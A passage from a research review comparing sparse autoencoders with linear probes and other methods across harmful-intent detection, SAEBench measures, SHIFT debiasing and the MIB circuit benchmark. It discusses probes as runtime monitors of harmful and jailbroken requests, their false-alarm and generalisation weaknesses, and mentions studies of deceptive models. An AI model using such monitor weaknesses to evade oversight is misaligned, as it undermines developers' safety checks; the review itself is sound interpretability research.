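SAE latents also come with labels that a researcher can look up in seconds, and they show several patterns in a dataset separately, whereas a probe blends everything into one direction. Kantamneni and colleagues think their method of inspecting probes would miss a false cue that was only the second or third strongest pattern. They suggest that SAEs might win a contest to diagnose many datasets quickly. However, the labels need checking. The latent that best identified places in Italy (AUROC 0.989) was labeled "names of researchers and scientific authors".

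### Harmful requests behind unseen jailbreaks

In the DeepMind study, Smith and colleagues used harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test set, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions. They disguised some of the harmful requests with jailbreaks, such as telling the model to play a character in a television show. They also made harmless requests from harmful text by changing the task, for example by asking only how many words the text contains. They labeled requests by what the user wanted, so a jailbroken request counted as harmful even if the model complied.

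This gave 4,046 training examples. The out-of-distribution set had 3,850 examples from other sources, including prompts that look toxic but aren't. It used two jailbreaks that were not in the training set ("evil confidant" and "Pliny") and two new harmless tasks (repeating a text in capitals and finding synonyms for its key words). The team trained on weaker jailbreaks to make the test harder.

A plain linear probe at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B had an AUROC of 1.0 on training and validation data and about 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts. No single SAE latent could fit the training set. An SAE probe that combined about 5 to 20 latents came close to the plain probe on familiar prompts but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the reverse of what the team had expected. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed roughly half of the gap.

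Full linear probes did worse on the SAE's reconstructions than on the original activations. The gap was only 0.0018 on familiar test prompts but 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, where the information the SAE left out mattered more.

Two features of the study complicate the comparison. The baseline scored 0.999, so the task could only show whether SAEs came close to it, not whether they could beat it. The plain probe also benefited from the SAEs. SAE latents had revealed formatting differences in the data, such as question marks that appeared only in the harmless prompts, and the team removed these differences before training the final probes. Smith and colleagues think they could have found them without SAEs, given more time.

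An AUROC of 0.999 doesn't guarantee a nearly perfect monitor, because AUROC measures only the ranking, and a monitor also needs a threshold for raising the alarm. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a monitor that wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest will raise about ten false alarms for every harmful request. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) reports that probes trained on one safety dataset transferred fairly well to others, but raised many false alarms on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots. Developers have still found probes good enough to use. According to *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026), linear probes have gone from an analysis tool to runtime monitors.

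Smith and colleagues called the probing results disheartening, but not enough on their own to explain their decision to cut back basic SAE research. They also considered known defects of SAE dictionaries and other groups' failures with SAEs in steering, probing, and making models forget dangerous knowledge. They turned to comparing models and to studying models trained to deceive and models that reason at length before answering. The team's work has since become more pragmatic, as Nanda (2025) explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

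### Marks and Nanda on what had failed

The post led to a public exchange between Nanda and Marks, who had both worked on SAEs and wanted better tests of interpretability. They disagreed about what this test had measured.

Nanda distinguished several hopes for SAEs. One was that they would find unknown unknowns, concepts nobody had thought to look for. Others were that they would represent concepts crisply and, ideally, break activations down completely into concepts people can understand. He thought the first hope was still promising but a weaker claim by itself. His team had tested the stronger hopes, and a crisp, complete decomposition should have done better at spotting harmful intent.

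Marks argued that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into understandable latents with nothing missing, a probe on a few of those latents might not generalise much better than an ordinary probe. He saw the experiment as a test of whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small number of sensible concepts. He considered that hypothesis reasonable, but thought the arguments for it were fairly weak and that it was not specific to SAEs. If the result counted against anything, he thought, it counted against interpretability in general, on a task where there had been little reason to expect interpretability to help.

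Even a perfect SAE could do worse than an ordinary probe if harmful intent is a mixture of many concepts, as Smith and colleagues had cautioned it might be. A probe limited to 16 latents has to leave out most of those concepts, while an ordinary probe can give each a little weight. A commenter on *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* added that the model may not represent the relevant concept at the layer under test, and that the baselines can still classify using loosely related features when this happens.

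Marks's argument doesn't explain all of DeepMind's results, however. The probe on the reconstructions could use every direction, so sparsity didn't limit it, but it still lost 0.048 on unfamiliar prompts. The SAEs caused that loss, since a perfect SAE would have reproduced the original activations exactly and the probe would have lost nothing.

Nanda replied that he had changed his mind based on all the evidence, and that his team disagreed about how much weight this experiment deserved. He would have been content with SAEs that came close to the probe. He took the size of the gap as a sign that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, either because the SAEs were bad or because harmful intent isn't a true concept for the model. Which explanation is correct hardly matters to someone who wants to detect harmful requests.

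Marks agreed that strong baselines should change people's minds, and drew two lessons for when a simple method turns out to do something that had seemed to require an SAE. First, the task was easier than it seemed, so the original success validated the SAE less than people thought. Second, tasks where interpretability beats the alternatives are rarer than people thought, which makes the whole field less important.

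When a baseline beats SAEs, how much that counts against SAEs and how much against interpretability as a whole depends on the baseline. When semantic search did well in an auditing game that Marks had helped to build, he took it almost entirely as a lesson about the field. With the plain probes that exposed faulty datasets, researchers had studied what the probes responded to, which is arguably interpretability too, so the credit mostly moved from SAEs to another interpretability method. In the harmful-intent study, by contrast, nobody needed to understand the probe's direction. Marks would count a probe used that way as an ordinary classifier, so its better performance weakens the case for interpretability as a whole.

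He said one fair test would be to have people use their understanding of the latents to decide which ones a classifier may use. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar on three of their tasks with altered test data. They gave a language model the labels of eight latents and asked it to rank them by relevance, putting suspicious ones last. Dropping the low-ranked latents raised the AUROC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, but on the third the probe needed all eight. These gains are small compared with the losses from the change of data. In the living-room task, the language model ranked last a latent supposedly about laboratory equipment, yet that latent transferred to French better than any other. The test is too small to settle much, but it suggests that choosing latents by their labels is only as reliable as the labels themselves.

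### How far the negative results reach

If a developer has labelled examples and wants a classifier for a language model, the evidence strongly supports training a plain probe and spending any spare effort on better data or on letting the probe read the whole text. This may not hold for every kind of model. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that SAE features classified images from unfamiliar sources better than the original activations did.

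Artificial data makes it easier to tell whether the fault lies with SAEs or with the idea of a dictionary, because researchers know the true concepts. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) trained plain probes to detect 4,096 planted features. The probes averaged 0.974 on F1, a score that rewards catching positives and penalises false alarms, while the best SAE scored about 0.88. The gap can't be due to targets that aren't real concepts, because every target was a planted feature. Current SAEs are therefore worse than a dictionary could be, as Nanda suspected.

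A correct dictionary can beat a probe on unfamiliar data. Suppose an activation has two entries, and the model represents a bridge as (1, 0), fog as (0, 1) and a ferry as (−1, −1). Every training passage mentions either a bridge in fog, which gives (1, 1), or a ferry in fog, which gives (−1, 0). A probe that uses the difference between them, (2, 1), as its direction scores the two kinds of passage 3 and −2, so a sensible threshold for "bridge" is 0.5. A new passage that mentions a bridge and a ferry has activation (0, −1) and scores −1, so the probe misses the bridge. Someone who knew the three directions, and that each passage contains at most two of these concepts, could work out that only a bridge and a ferry add up to (0, −1).

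In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) ran controlled experiments of this kind at larger scale. When they used the true dictionary and a procedure that solves for the active concepts separately on each input, they recovered new combinations of concepts almost perfectly. SAEs failed because the directions in their dictionaries were substantially wrong, and replacing the SAE's quick estimate with the slower procedure did not fix this. On Pythia-70M, a small real model, a dictionary combined with the slower procedure beat probes on the raw activations. On Gemma-2-2B, they report that this method beat a common type of SAE on all eight datasets.

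This supports Nanda's view that a good decomposition should help, at least when the label depends on one concept in the dictionary, as "bridge" does in the example. Marks's doubt is about labels like harmful intent, which may not reduce to a few concepts however good the dictionary is. Neither DeepMind's experiment nor the artificial ones can show whether harmful intent does.

The supervised results are also weak evidence about cases where nobody has examples of what they want to detect. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) trained detectors on safe text alone to flag anything unusual. For one such method, on models of at least 8 billion weights, using SAE latents instead of activations raised the average AUROC from 0.692 to 0.806. That is still far below what probes achieve with labels.

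Marks attributes only about 35 per cent of interpretability's expected value to finding things nobody anticipated. He expects more from cases where people know what worries them but can't collect data that isolates it. For example, a model that reports what it believes and a model that reports what its user believes will give the same answers whenever the user is right, and examples that separate the two may be hard to get. One participant in the discussion doubted that such cases would be common if people put as much effort into the data as into interpretability. Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets can't settle this disagreement, because they all came with labels for the property being classified.

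## SAEBench, eight measures of a sparse autoencoder

SAEBench mostly compares SAEs with each other, whereas AxBench and the probing studies compare them with other kinds of method. SAEBench is meant to help people who train SAEs choose a design, dictionary size and level of sparsity without relying on reconstruction accuracy alone.

Karvonen and colleagues use an extreme case to show how reconstruction can mislead. An SAE with an unlimited dictionary could assign a separate latent to each activation the model produces. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active latent, but the dictionary would explain nothing because it would only list the activations.

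The team trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, on Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. Every SAE was trained on the same text in the same order.

### The eight measures

| Kind | Measure | What the test does | What a good score shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | Loss recovered | Replaces activations with the SAE's reconstructions and checks how well the model still predicts text | The SAE keeps most of what the model uses on ordinary text |
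| Proxy | Automated interpretability | Has a language model describe a latent, then guess from the description which passages activate it | Short labels predict when latents are active |
| Separation | Sparse probing | Classifies passages using only the latent that best matches a given concept | Single latents match concepts that people can name |
| Separation | Feature absorption | Checks whether a latent such as "starts with S" misses some words that start with S | General latents have few exceptions |
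| Separation | RAVEL | Swaps latents so that the model places Paris in Japan but still has Parisians speaking French | Different facts about one thing have different latents |
| Separation | Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Deletes the latents for one class, such as dentists, and checks the probes for that class and for others | Related concepts have different latents |
| Separation, with a practical use | Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Deletes the latents for an unwanted cue that a classifier has learned | A few latents contain most of the cue and little else |
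| Practical task | Unlearning | Suppresses latents that are active on text about dangerous biology | The model loses that knowledge and keeps the rest |

Loss recovered is (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀), where H is the model's normal prediction error, H* is its error when the SAE's reconstructions replace the activations, and H₀ is its error when zeros replace them. If H is 3, H* is 3.4 and H₀ is 11, loss recovered is 7.6/8, or 95 per cent.

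The automated interpretability test is fairly easy, though it sounds closer to what an investigator needs. The language model sees 14 passages for each latent, ten picked at random and four chosen because they activate it. If none of the random passages activate the latent, a model that always answered "no" would be right 71 per cent of the time. A label that is much too broad can also score well, because the model only has to use it to tell the latent's passages from random text.

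Karvonen and colleagues also trained SAEs on an untrained copy of Pythia-1B with random weights. These SAEs did much worse than SAEs from the trained model on sparse probing and SCR, but their interpretability scores were only slightly lower. A high interpretability score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found anything the model learned.

### Female names except Lily

Feature absorption is a side effect of rewarding sparsity. Suppose an SAE has one latent for female names and another for the name "Lily". Both should be active on "Lily", but the SAE can activate one fewer latent by adding the female-name direction to the "Lily" latent and leaving the general one off. The general latent then means "female names except Lily", although its label will probably still be "female names".

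Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, saw this happen in a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent was active on "she", "girl", "Sue" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent was inactive on "Lily", which had its own latent.

SAEBench measures absorption with first letters, because it is easy to check which words start with S. A plain probe finds the direction for "starts with S". The test then identifies the main S latents. For each word, it compares how much of that direction they contribute (M) with how much other latents contribute (A). When the main latents don't supply all of the direction, absorption is A / (A + M). If the "starts with S" latent contributes 1 on the word "short" and a latent for "short" contributes 3, absorption is 0.75. The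 benchmark averages this over the words the probe classifies correctly and reports one minus the average, so higher is better.

A defect can improve the score even on this measure. In a trial version of SAEBench from December 2024, ReLU SAEs, the oldest design, had relatively little absorption. After the team improved how it trained them, they had the most of any design. The earlier ReLU SAEs had many dead latents, which are never active and so can't absorb anything, and Karvonen and colleagues think this explains the first result.

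### The Matryoshka result

Bussmann and colleagues designed the Matryoshka SAE to prevent absorption. It trains several dictionaries at once, each nested inside the next like Russian dolls, and each has to reconstruct the activation without help from the larger ones. Leaving out a minor term, training minimises

Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²,

where x is the activation and x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. Suppose the female-name latent is among the first 1,000 and the "Lily" latent is not. If the female-name latent were off on "Lily", the 1,000-latent dictionary would reconstruct that word badly, so the SAE no longer gains by leaving it off.

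The Matryoshka SAE ranked fifth of seven designs on reconstruction, the usual measure, among SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with 65,000 latents and fewer than 100 active at a time. With 40 to 200 active latents, it came first on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP, and first or close to it on sparse probing. It led by 30 to 40 per cent on absorption and SCR. Larger dictionaries made most other designs worse on these two measures, but the Matryoshka SAE generally improved on SCR and got only slightly worse on absorption.

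A developer who chose an SAE by reconstruction would thus have passed over the Matryoshka SAE, the design that separates concepts best. But its advantage shrank or disappeared with smaller dictionaries, and on Pythia-160M it had no advantage on SCR. With more than 200 active latents, it was often no better than the others. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also points out that nothing in the training guarantees the same useful latents from one run to the next, so two investigators who each trained an SAE on the same model might have different latents to read.

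The Matryoshka SAE also did not score highest on unlearning, the most practical of the eight measures. The test uses multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and counts only interventions that leave accuracy on unrelated subjects above 99 per cent. The old ReLU design did about as well as the newer ones. This is weak evidence either way, because Gemma-2-2B knew enough to be worth testing on only one of the existing unlearning test sets. But the result means the case for the Matryoshka design rests mainly on its ability to separate concepts, which people assume will be useful, and much less on a demonstrated use.

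### Male professors and female nurses

SCR is the separation measure closest to a practical task. It is based on SHIFT, which Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Sparse Feature Circuits* as a way to repair a classifier without the data such repairs normally need.

The example uses Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. The classifier has to tell professors from nurses, but all the professors in its training data are men and all the nurses are women. Because profession and gender match perfectly in this data, the classifier learns some of both. The standard remedy is to add biographies of female professors and male nurses, but the experiment assumes that none are available.

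In SHIFT, a researcher ranks SAE latents by their influence on the classifier and checks what each one responds to. She then sets to zero those unrelated to the task, which here are mostly latents for gender. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post that later re-examined the experiment on Pythia-70M, reports that the biased classifier was right 63 per cent of the time on a balanced test set, compared with 93 per cent for one trained on balanced data. Zeroing 55 latents raised the biased classifier's accuracy to 88.5 per cent, and further training on the biased data raised it to 93.

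Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned this into an automatic test by replacing the researcher. In the version that SAEBench adopted, a second probe learns to predict the unwanted cue, here gender, and each latent gets the score

(d · p)(a₁ − a₀),

where d is the latent's direction, p is the gender probe's direction, and a₁ and a₀ are the latent's average activations on biographies of women and of men. A latent scores high if it points the same way as the probe and is much more active for one gender. The test deletes the latents with the largest scores, usually 20 of them, and calculates

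(accuracy after deletion − biased accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − biased accuracy).

With SHIFT's figures, this gives (88.5 − 63) / (93 − 63) = 0.85, so the deletions closed 85 per cent of the gap.

On Gemma-2-2B, probes mostly learned profession, so Karvonen and colleagues often ran the test in reverse, deleting the latents for profession and checking whether the classifier got better at gender. For professors and nurses, deleting latents from the best SAE raised accuracy on gender from 64 to 83 per cent and lowered accuracy on profession from 86 to 65. This still tests whether the two concepts have different latents, but it doesn't produce a classifier that anyone would want to use.

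### Deleting the words instead

The post on SHIFT reports a much simpler repair, deleting pronouns and titles such as "she", "his" and "Mrs" from the biographies before training. A probe trained on the remaining text reached 93.7 per cent, slightly above the 93 per cent that SHIFT reached with further training.

In that comparison, the word-deletion probe read layer 1 of the model and SHIFT's probe read layer 4. At layer 4, word deletion reached only 86.5 per cent, so SHIFT did better. But someone who wants a classifier can use whichever layer works best.

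The post also reports that SHIFT had mostly been acting on words. Ten of the 55 latents belonged to the embedding, the model's first step, which represents each token without context. Deleting only those ten gave 85.6 per cent accuracy. Deleting only the other 45 gave 84 per cent, but accuracy on the worst-performing group, such as male nurses, fell to 58.5 per cent, compared with 76 when all 55 were deleted. An SAE that had learned only which words are gendered could therefore have done well.

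The same problem affects attempts to use the task to rank SAEs. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) applied SHIFT with SAEs trained further on relevant text and raised accuracy on the worst group from 76 to 88.5 per cent, a large improvement over ordinary SAEs. However, word deletion at layer 1 reached 89.2 per cent.

This doesn't prove that SHIFT fails on harder problems, and its defenders can argue that it should still work when the unwanted cue can't be reduced to a list of words. But if SHIFT succeeded here because it amounted to deleting words, it may fail wherever deleting words fails. Settling this requires comparing the two methods on such a task. SAEBench's other SCR dataset, Amazon reviews, might be a fairer test, since reviewers can express unhappiness with a product in many ways that no short list of words would catch. On Gemma-2-2B, where the test often removes profession, the equivalent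 baseline would delete words that reveal somebody's job, which is also harder to do with a list.

SHIFT also has an advantage over word deletion, because a researcher reading latents might discover that gender is the problem, whereas someone deleting gendered words has to know it already. SCR does not measure this advantage, because it starts with a known cue and trains a probe on it. Karvonen and colleagues justified the shortcut in 2024 by showing that SHIFT scores with and without a language model's check on the latents correlate at 0.81. That correlation supports using the quicker test to rank SAEs, but it is little evidence of whether a person would have noticed the bias.

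### Do more interpretable SAEs steer better?

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEBench's interpretability score predicts AxBench's steering score. They trained 90 SAEs on three models, covering five SAE designs and six sparsity levels, and used Kendall's τ to compare how the two scores ranked them. τ is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair of SAEs, 0 if they agree on half, and −1 if they agree on none.

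The rank correlation (τ) between interpretability and steering performance was 0.30, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable SAE of a pair was also better for steering about 65 per cent of the time. The correlation was strongest for the sparsest SAEs (0.54 with about 50 active latents) and had disappeared at about 500.

Arad and colleagues had found that many latents barely affect what a model writes, so Wang and colleagues looked for those with larger effects. They amplified one latent at a time and measured how much the probability of the model's most likely next token changed. Steering only with latents that caused large changes roughly doubled the average scores, for example from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma-2-2B. Among these latents, τ fell to 0.08, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The doubling may somewhat overstate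 the improvement, since Wang and colleagues tried several groups of latents for each SAE and kept the group that steered best.

The interpretability score is therefore a poor guide for a developer choosing an SAE for steering. The study tested only one of the eight measures and did not include the Matryoshka SAE among its five designs, so it does not show whether absorption or SCR would predict steering any better. Wang and colleagues still expect readable labels to help with work other than steering, such as filtering training data.

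### What an auditor could take from the scores

A top score on SAEBench shows that an SAE beats other SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that baseline methods do better than SAEs on several of the tasks, which they kept to cover more aspects of an SAE. On RAVEL, a method trained with labels scored 0.87, which the team treats as a ceiling for SAEs to approach. Some measures also use plain probes as their reference. The absorption test takes a probe's direction as the true one, and an SCR score of 1 means only that the repaired classifier performs as well as a probe trained on balanced data. The team also warns against comparing scores across models. On TPP, SAEs from the random-weight model scored higher than SAEs from the trained one.

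All of the measures except loss recovered and automated interpretability start from something the experimenter has named, such as a profession, a first letter or a body of biology text. Automated interpretability is the more relevant exception for an investigator like the one examining the travel assistant, because she works by reading labels, but the test is too lenient to show whether a particular label is right. Loss recovered is only weakly relevant to assurance, since an SAE could recover 99 per cent of the loss on ordinary text and still drop a concept that matters only in rare conversations.

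Absorption may matter most to her, even though SAEBench tests it with spelling. Suppose she suspects the assistant of pushing certain destinations and checks a latent labelled "sales pitch". If a narrower latent for travel offers has absorbed those cases, the general one will be inactive on the answers she is worried about, and she may wrongly clear the assistant. An SAE with little absorption makes this mistake less likely if the result for first letters also holds for sales pitches, which SAEBench doesn't test.

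Karvonen and colleagues recognise that their measures may miss the insights researchers gain from studying latents by hand. SHIFT originally included some of that work, since a person had to read the latents and decide which ones didn't belong. To score that step, researchers would have to give people a classifier without telling them what was wrong with it, and count how often they found the problem.

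## The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark and the search for known mechanisms

Amodei's account of how Claude gets from Dallas to Austin describes steps inside the model. AxBench and the probing studies can't show whether such an account is right, because they score only what a method detects or makes the model write. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduce the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark for claims of this kind. It has two tracks. The circuit localisation track tests whether a method can find the parts of a model that carry out a task. The causal variable localisation track tests whether it can find where the model stores one intermediate value, such as the 1 carried when adding 17 and 25.

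The team includes people from both sides of the argument over SAE steering. Geiger also worked on AxBench, while Mueller, Dana Arad and Yonatan Belinkov defended SAEs in the paper that filtered out latents with low output scores.

Both tracks use four tasks. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the right answer is "Mary". The arithmetic task is adding or subtracting numbers of up to two digits. The third task is multiple-choice questions whose answers are in the prompt. For example, the prompt states that salmon meat is pink, and the model must give the letter of the option "pink". The fourth is ARC, a set of school science questions. Interpretability researchers had studied the first two tasks heavily and the other two very little, so a method can't win just by being tuned to the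 familiar tasks. The second track also uses RAVEL, the test about cities that appears in SAEBench.

Four of the five models are public: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 117 million weights. The benchmark doesn't use every model for every task, because there is little point in looking for a mechanism in a model that can't do the task. GPT-2 Small gets 92 per cent of the IOI sentences right but only 6 per cent of the colour questions. The fifth is a tiny model that the team trained to do IOI with a circuit they had chosen.

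### What counts as a good circuit

A language model can be drawn as a graph. The nodes are its components, mainly attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. An edge connects a component to a later one that uses its output. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges that is thought to do a particular task.

Researchers test circuits by activation patching: running the model on one input while replacing some of its activations with those from another. Suppose the correct answer, pink, is option D in the original question and option C in a second, counterfactual question. Researchers patch everything outside the circuit with activations from the second question, which pushes the model towards C. If the circuit is enough for the task, the model still answers D. Some researchers prefer this to setting activations to zero, because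 every component keeps a value that it takes on some input.

Faithfulness measures how much of the model's behaviour the circuit preserves:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)).

Here m is the model's raw score for the original answer's token minus its raw score for the counterfactual answer's token. N is the whole model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit patched, and ∅ is the model with everything patched. If m is 4 for the whole model, −4 for the fully patched model, and 3 for the circuit, then f is 7/8, or 0.875.

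A larger circuit is usually more faithful, so comparing two methods at one size could be misleading. Mueller and colleagues therefore measure f for circuits that contain from 0.1 to 100 per cent of the edges, and summarise the results in two scores:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk and CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk,

where Cₖ is the circuit that a method finds when it may keep a share k of the edges. The team estimates both integrals from ten sizes. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, rewards finding the parts that help with the task, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, rewards circuits that behave like the model, so 0 is best.

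A circuit that does the task better than the whole model scores well on CPR but is penalised on CMD. On IOI with Gemma-2-2B, one method had a CPR of 3.20, which means that its circuits scored the right name much higher relative to the wrong one than the whole model did. They had left out the parts of the model that work against the right answer. Such circuits may be fine for someone who wants to know what makes the model good at a task, but they describe the whole model poorly.

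Both scores give small circuits very little weight. Circuits that recovered none of the model's task performance with up to 5 per cent of its edges, but all of it with 10 per cent or more, would have a CMD of about 0.075. That looks good compared with about 0.75 for randomly chosen circuits, but a tenth of a large model's edges is too many for anyone to read through.

### Attribution methods and learned masks

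The obvious way to find a circuit is to patch one edge at a time and see how much m changes, but this takes a separate run for every edge, which is too slow for the larger models. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the change in each activation by the slope of m, the rate at which m changes with that activation. If patching would lower an activation by 3 and the slope is 0.5, the estimated effect is a fall of 1.5 in m. The estimate is poor when the slope varies between the original and the counterfactual, so a refinement called integrated gradients averages the slope at several points between them.

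Mask optimisation instead trains a number between 0 and 1 for every edge, keeping the masked model's output close to the original while penalising the number of edges kept. Information flow routes keeps edges whose output resembles what the next component receives, without any patching.

The table shows CMD for the three settings where the team could run every method. The last column gives how well each method ranked the true edges above the others in the model with the chosen circuit.

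| Method | IOI, GPT-2 Small (CMD) | IOI, Qwen (CMD) | Colour questions, Qwen (CMD) | Known circuit (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution, slopes averaged from the inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Attribution, slopes averaged at each layer | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Plain attribution | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| One edge at a time | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
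| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |

Across all settings, the method in the first row did best on both CPR and CMD. It was weakest on the harder science questions, where its CMD on Llama was 0.22. The learned mask is competitive on models where it fits in memory, but it does not fit for Gemma or Llama.

Patching one edge at a time did surprisingly badly outside GPT-2 Small, even though it measures the effects that attribution methods only estimate. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow. They also note that the effects of removing edges separately may not predict the effect of removing them together.

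The last column gives reason to doubt that a faithful circuit is the true one. Information flow routes had by far the worst CMD of the serious methods on GPT-2 Small, but in the model with the known circuit it tied with the method that did best overall. Plain attribution had a much better CMD on IOI with counterfactual activations than with average ones (0.03 versus 0.29 on GPT-2 Small), but average activations did slightly better on the known circuit (0.78 versus 0.73). This is probably because MIB also uses counterfactual activations to measure CMD, which favours methods that use them. The known-circuit results come from one small model and one circuit, so they can't establish a general ranking.

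### Copying a carried digit from one sum to another

The second track starts from a hypothesis about the steps a model goes through. Suppose a researcher thinks that a model adds the way children learn to: it adds the units, carries a 1 if they come to more than 9, and then adds the tens. She also thinks she knows which part of an activation holds the carry. MIB tests this with an interchange intervention:

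1. Run the model on 17 + 25. The units come to 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42.
2. Run it on a second sum, 30 + 47, and record the activation. The units come to 7, so the carry is 0.
3. Work out what should happen if the second carry replaced the first. The tens digit becomes 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 and the units digit stays 2, so the answer should be 32.
4. Run the model on 17 + 25 again, overwriting the part of the activation that supposedly holds the carry with its value from the second sum.
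5. Check whether the model answers 32.

The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of pairs for which the model gives the predicted answer. An output of 32 is quite strong evidence for a single trial, because neither sum equals 32.

In the simplest case, the part to overwrite is the activation's component along one unit vector u. If h is the activation from the first sum and h′ the one from the second, the new activation is h + (h′·u − h·u)u. For example, if u = (0.6, 0.8), h = (2, 1) and h′ = (1, −2), the components of h and h′ along u are 2 and −1, so the new activation is (2, 1) − 3(0.6, 0.8) = (0.2, −1.4). Its component along u is now −1, matching h′, and its component perpendicular to u is the same as that of h.

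Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such directions. It starts with random directions at right angles to each other, performs the swap on many training pairs, and adjusts the directions until the model's answers match the predictions. These predictions come from the researcher's hypothesis, so DAS needs a hypothesis before it can begin. For the carry, Mueller and colleagues had DAS learn 16 directions.

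The other methods take an existing set of features and learn only which of them to swap, instead of learning new directions for the variable. The features can be the individual entries of the activation, its principal components (the directions in which activations vary most), or SAE latents.

### Supervised directions beat SAE latents

The next table gives interchange intervention accuracy as an average over the layers of the model, with the best layer in brackets.

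| Features swapped | Position of the right option, Gemma | Position of the right option, Llama | A city's continent, Gemma | Carry, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by DAS | 77 (93) | 77 (91) | 75 (85) | 54 (65) |
| Selected entries | 63 (84) | 66 (73) | 66 (71) | 47 (58) |
| Selected principal components | 52 (81) | 53 (74) | 63 (70) | 37 (56) |
| Selected SAE latents | 51 (65) | 58 (65) | 64 (72) | 38 (55) |
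| The whole activation | 44 (77) | 46 (68) | 48 (62) | 35 (45) |

The first two columns concern the colour questions. The hypothesis is that the model first works out the right option's position and then looks up its letter. In a suitable pair, the first question lists pink fourth, as D, and the second, lettered E, Z, F and L, lists pink third, as F. If the swap moves only the position, the model should answer C, the third letter of the first question. If it moves the letter itself, the model should answer F. DAS could separate position from letter in many layers, which is fairly good evidence that the models use this intermediate step.

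DAS should be expected to win because it is the only method that learns its features from the predictions. The comparison between SAE latents and plain entries of the activation is more informative, and the SAEs do no better there and usually somewhat worse. Mueller and colleagues note one exception on their project page, the continent variable on Gemma, where the SAE leads by one point at the best layer but trails by two on average.

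This result is harder to explain away than the AxBench scores, which could be due to wrong labels and badly chosen latents. MIB doesn't use labels, and it selects latents by training on the effects of swapping them. Inaccurate reconstruction can't explain the result either, because the team added back whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. The public SAEs in this test may still be poor ones, or SAEs may be bad at representing variables like "third option" even though they do better with topics.

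### A carry that was probably something else

The scores for the carry are low, but less carefully chosen pairs would have made them misleadingly high. Half of the pairs are random. The other half, such as 17 + 75 and 11 + 71, keep the tens digits the same and change only whether there is a carry. On these carry-only pairs, DAS seemed to find the carry in Llama's middle layers.

DAS had probably found the tens digit of the answer. The first sum is 92 and the second is 82. Replacing the carry in the first sum should change 92 to 82, but so should replacing the 9 with the 8 from the second answer. The two replacements give the same result for every carry-only pair. DAS failed completely on the random pairs, where the results can differ. If the second sum is 30 + 47 = 77, for example, replacing the carry still gives 82, while replacing the tens digit gives 72.

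The overall scores combine both kinds of pair. An intervention that did nothing would be right on about half of the random pairs, where the carry happens to be the same in both sums, and on none of the other kind, so it would score around 25. On Gemma, no method averaged more than 33, and Mueller and colleagues describe those results as chance-level. They suggest that the models may not have a carry variable or may store it nonlinearly.

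Someone who tested only the carry-only pairs could have published a convincing but wrong account of how Llama adds. The error showed up in the random pairs because their carry and the answer's tens digit can vary separately.

### The BlackboxNLP contest

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, ran a contest on MIB in 2025. Four teams entered ten methods, eight of them for finding circuits (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*).

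One team averaged the edge scores from several attribution methods and a learned mask. The averaged scores gave a CPR on IOI of 2.43 with GPT-2 Small and 1.88 with Qwen. The best attribution method in MIB's own results on the hidden test data reached 1.89 and 1.73, but patching one edge at a time had already reached 2.39 with GPT-2 Small.

Another team removed edges that seemed to help on one sample of the data and hurt on the next. This raised CPR on IOI with Llama from 2.04 to 2.39 and made almost no difference with the other three models. On the colour questions with Llama, the method's CMD was 0.45, far worse than the 0.12 of the best existing methods. Some of these gains look different in the contest report's tables, because the figures for the older methods match those for MIB's public test data, while the entrants were scored on the hidden data. Arad and colleagues conclude that there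 is no clear winner and that the best method depends on the measure.

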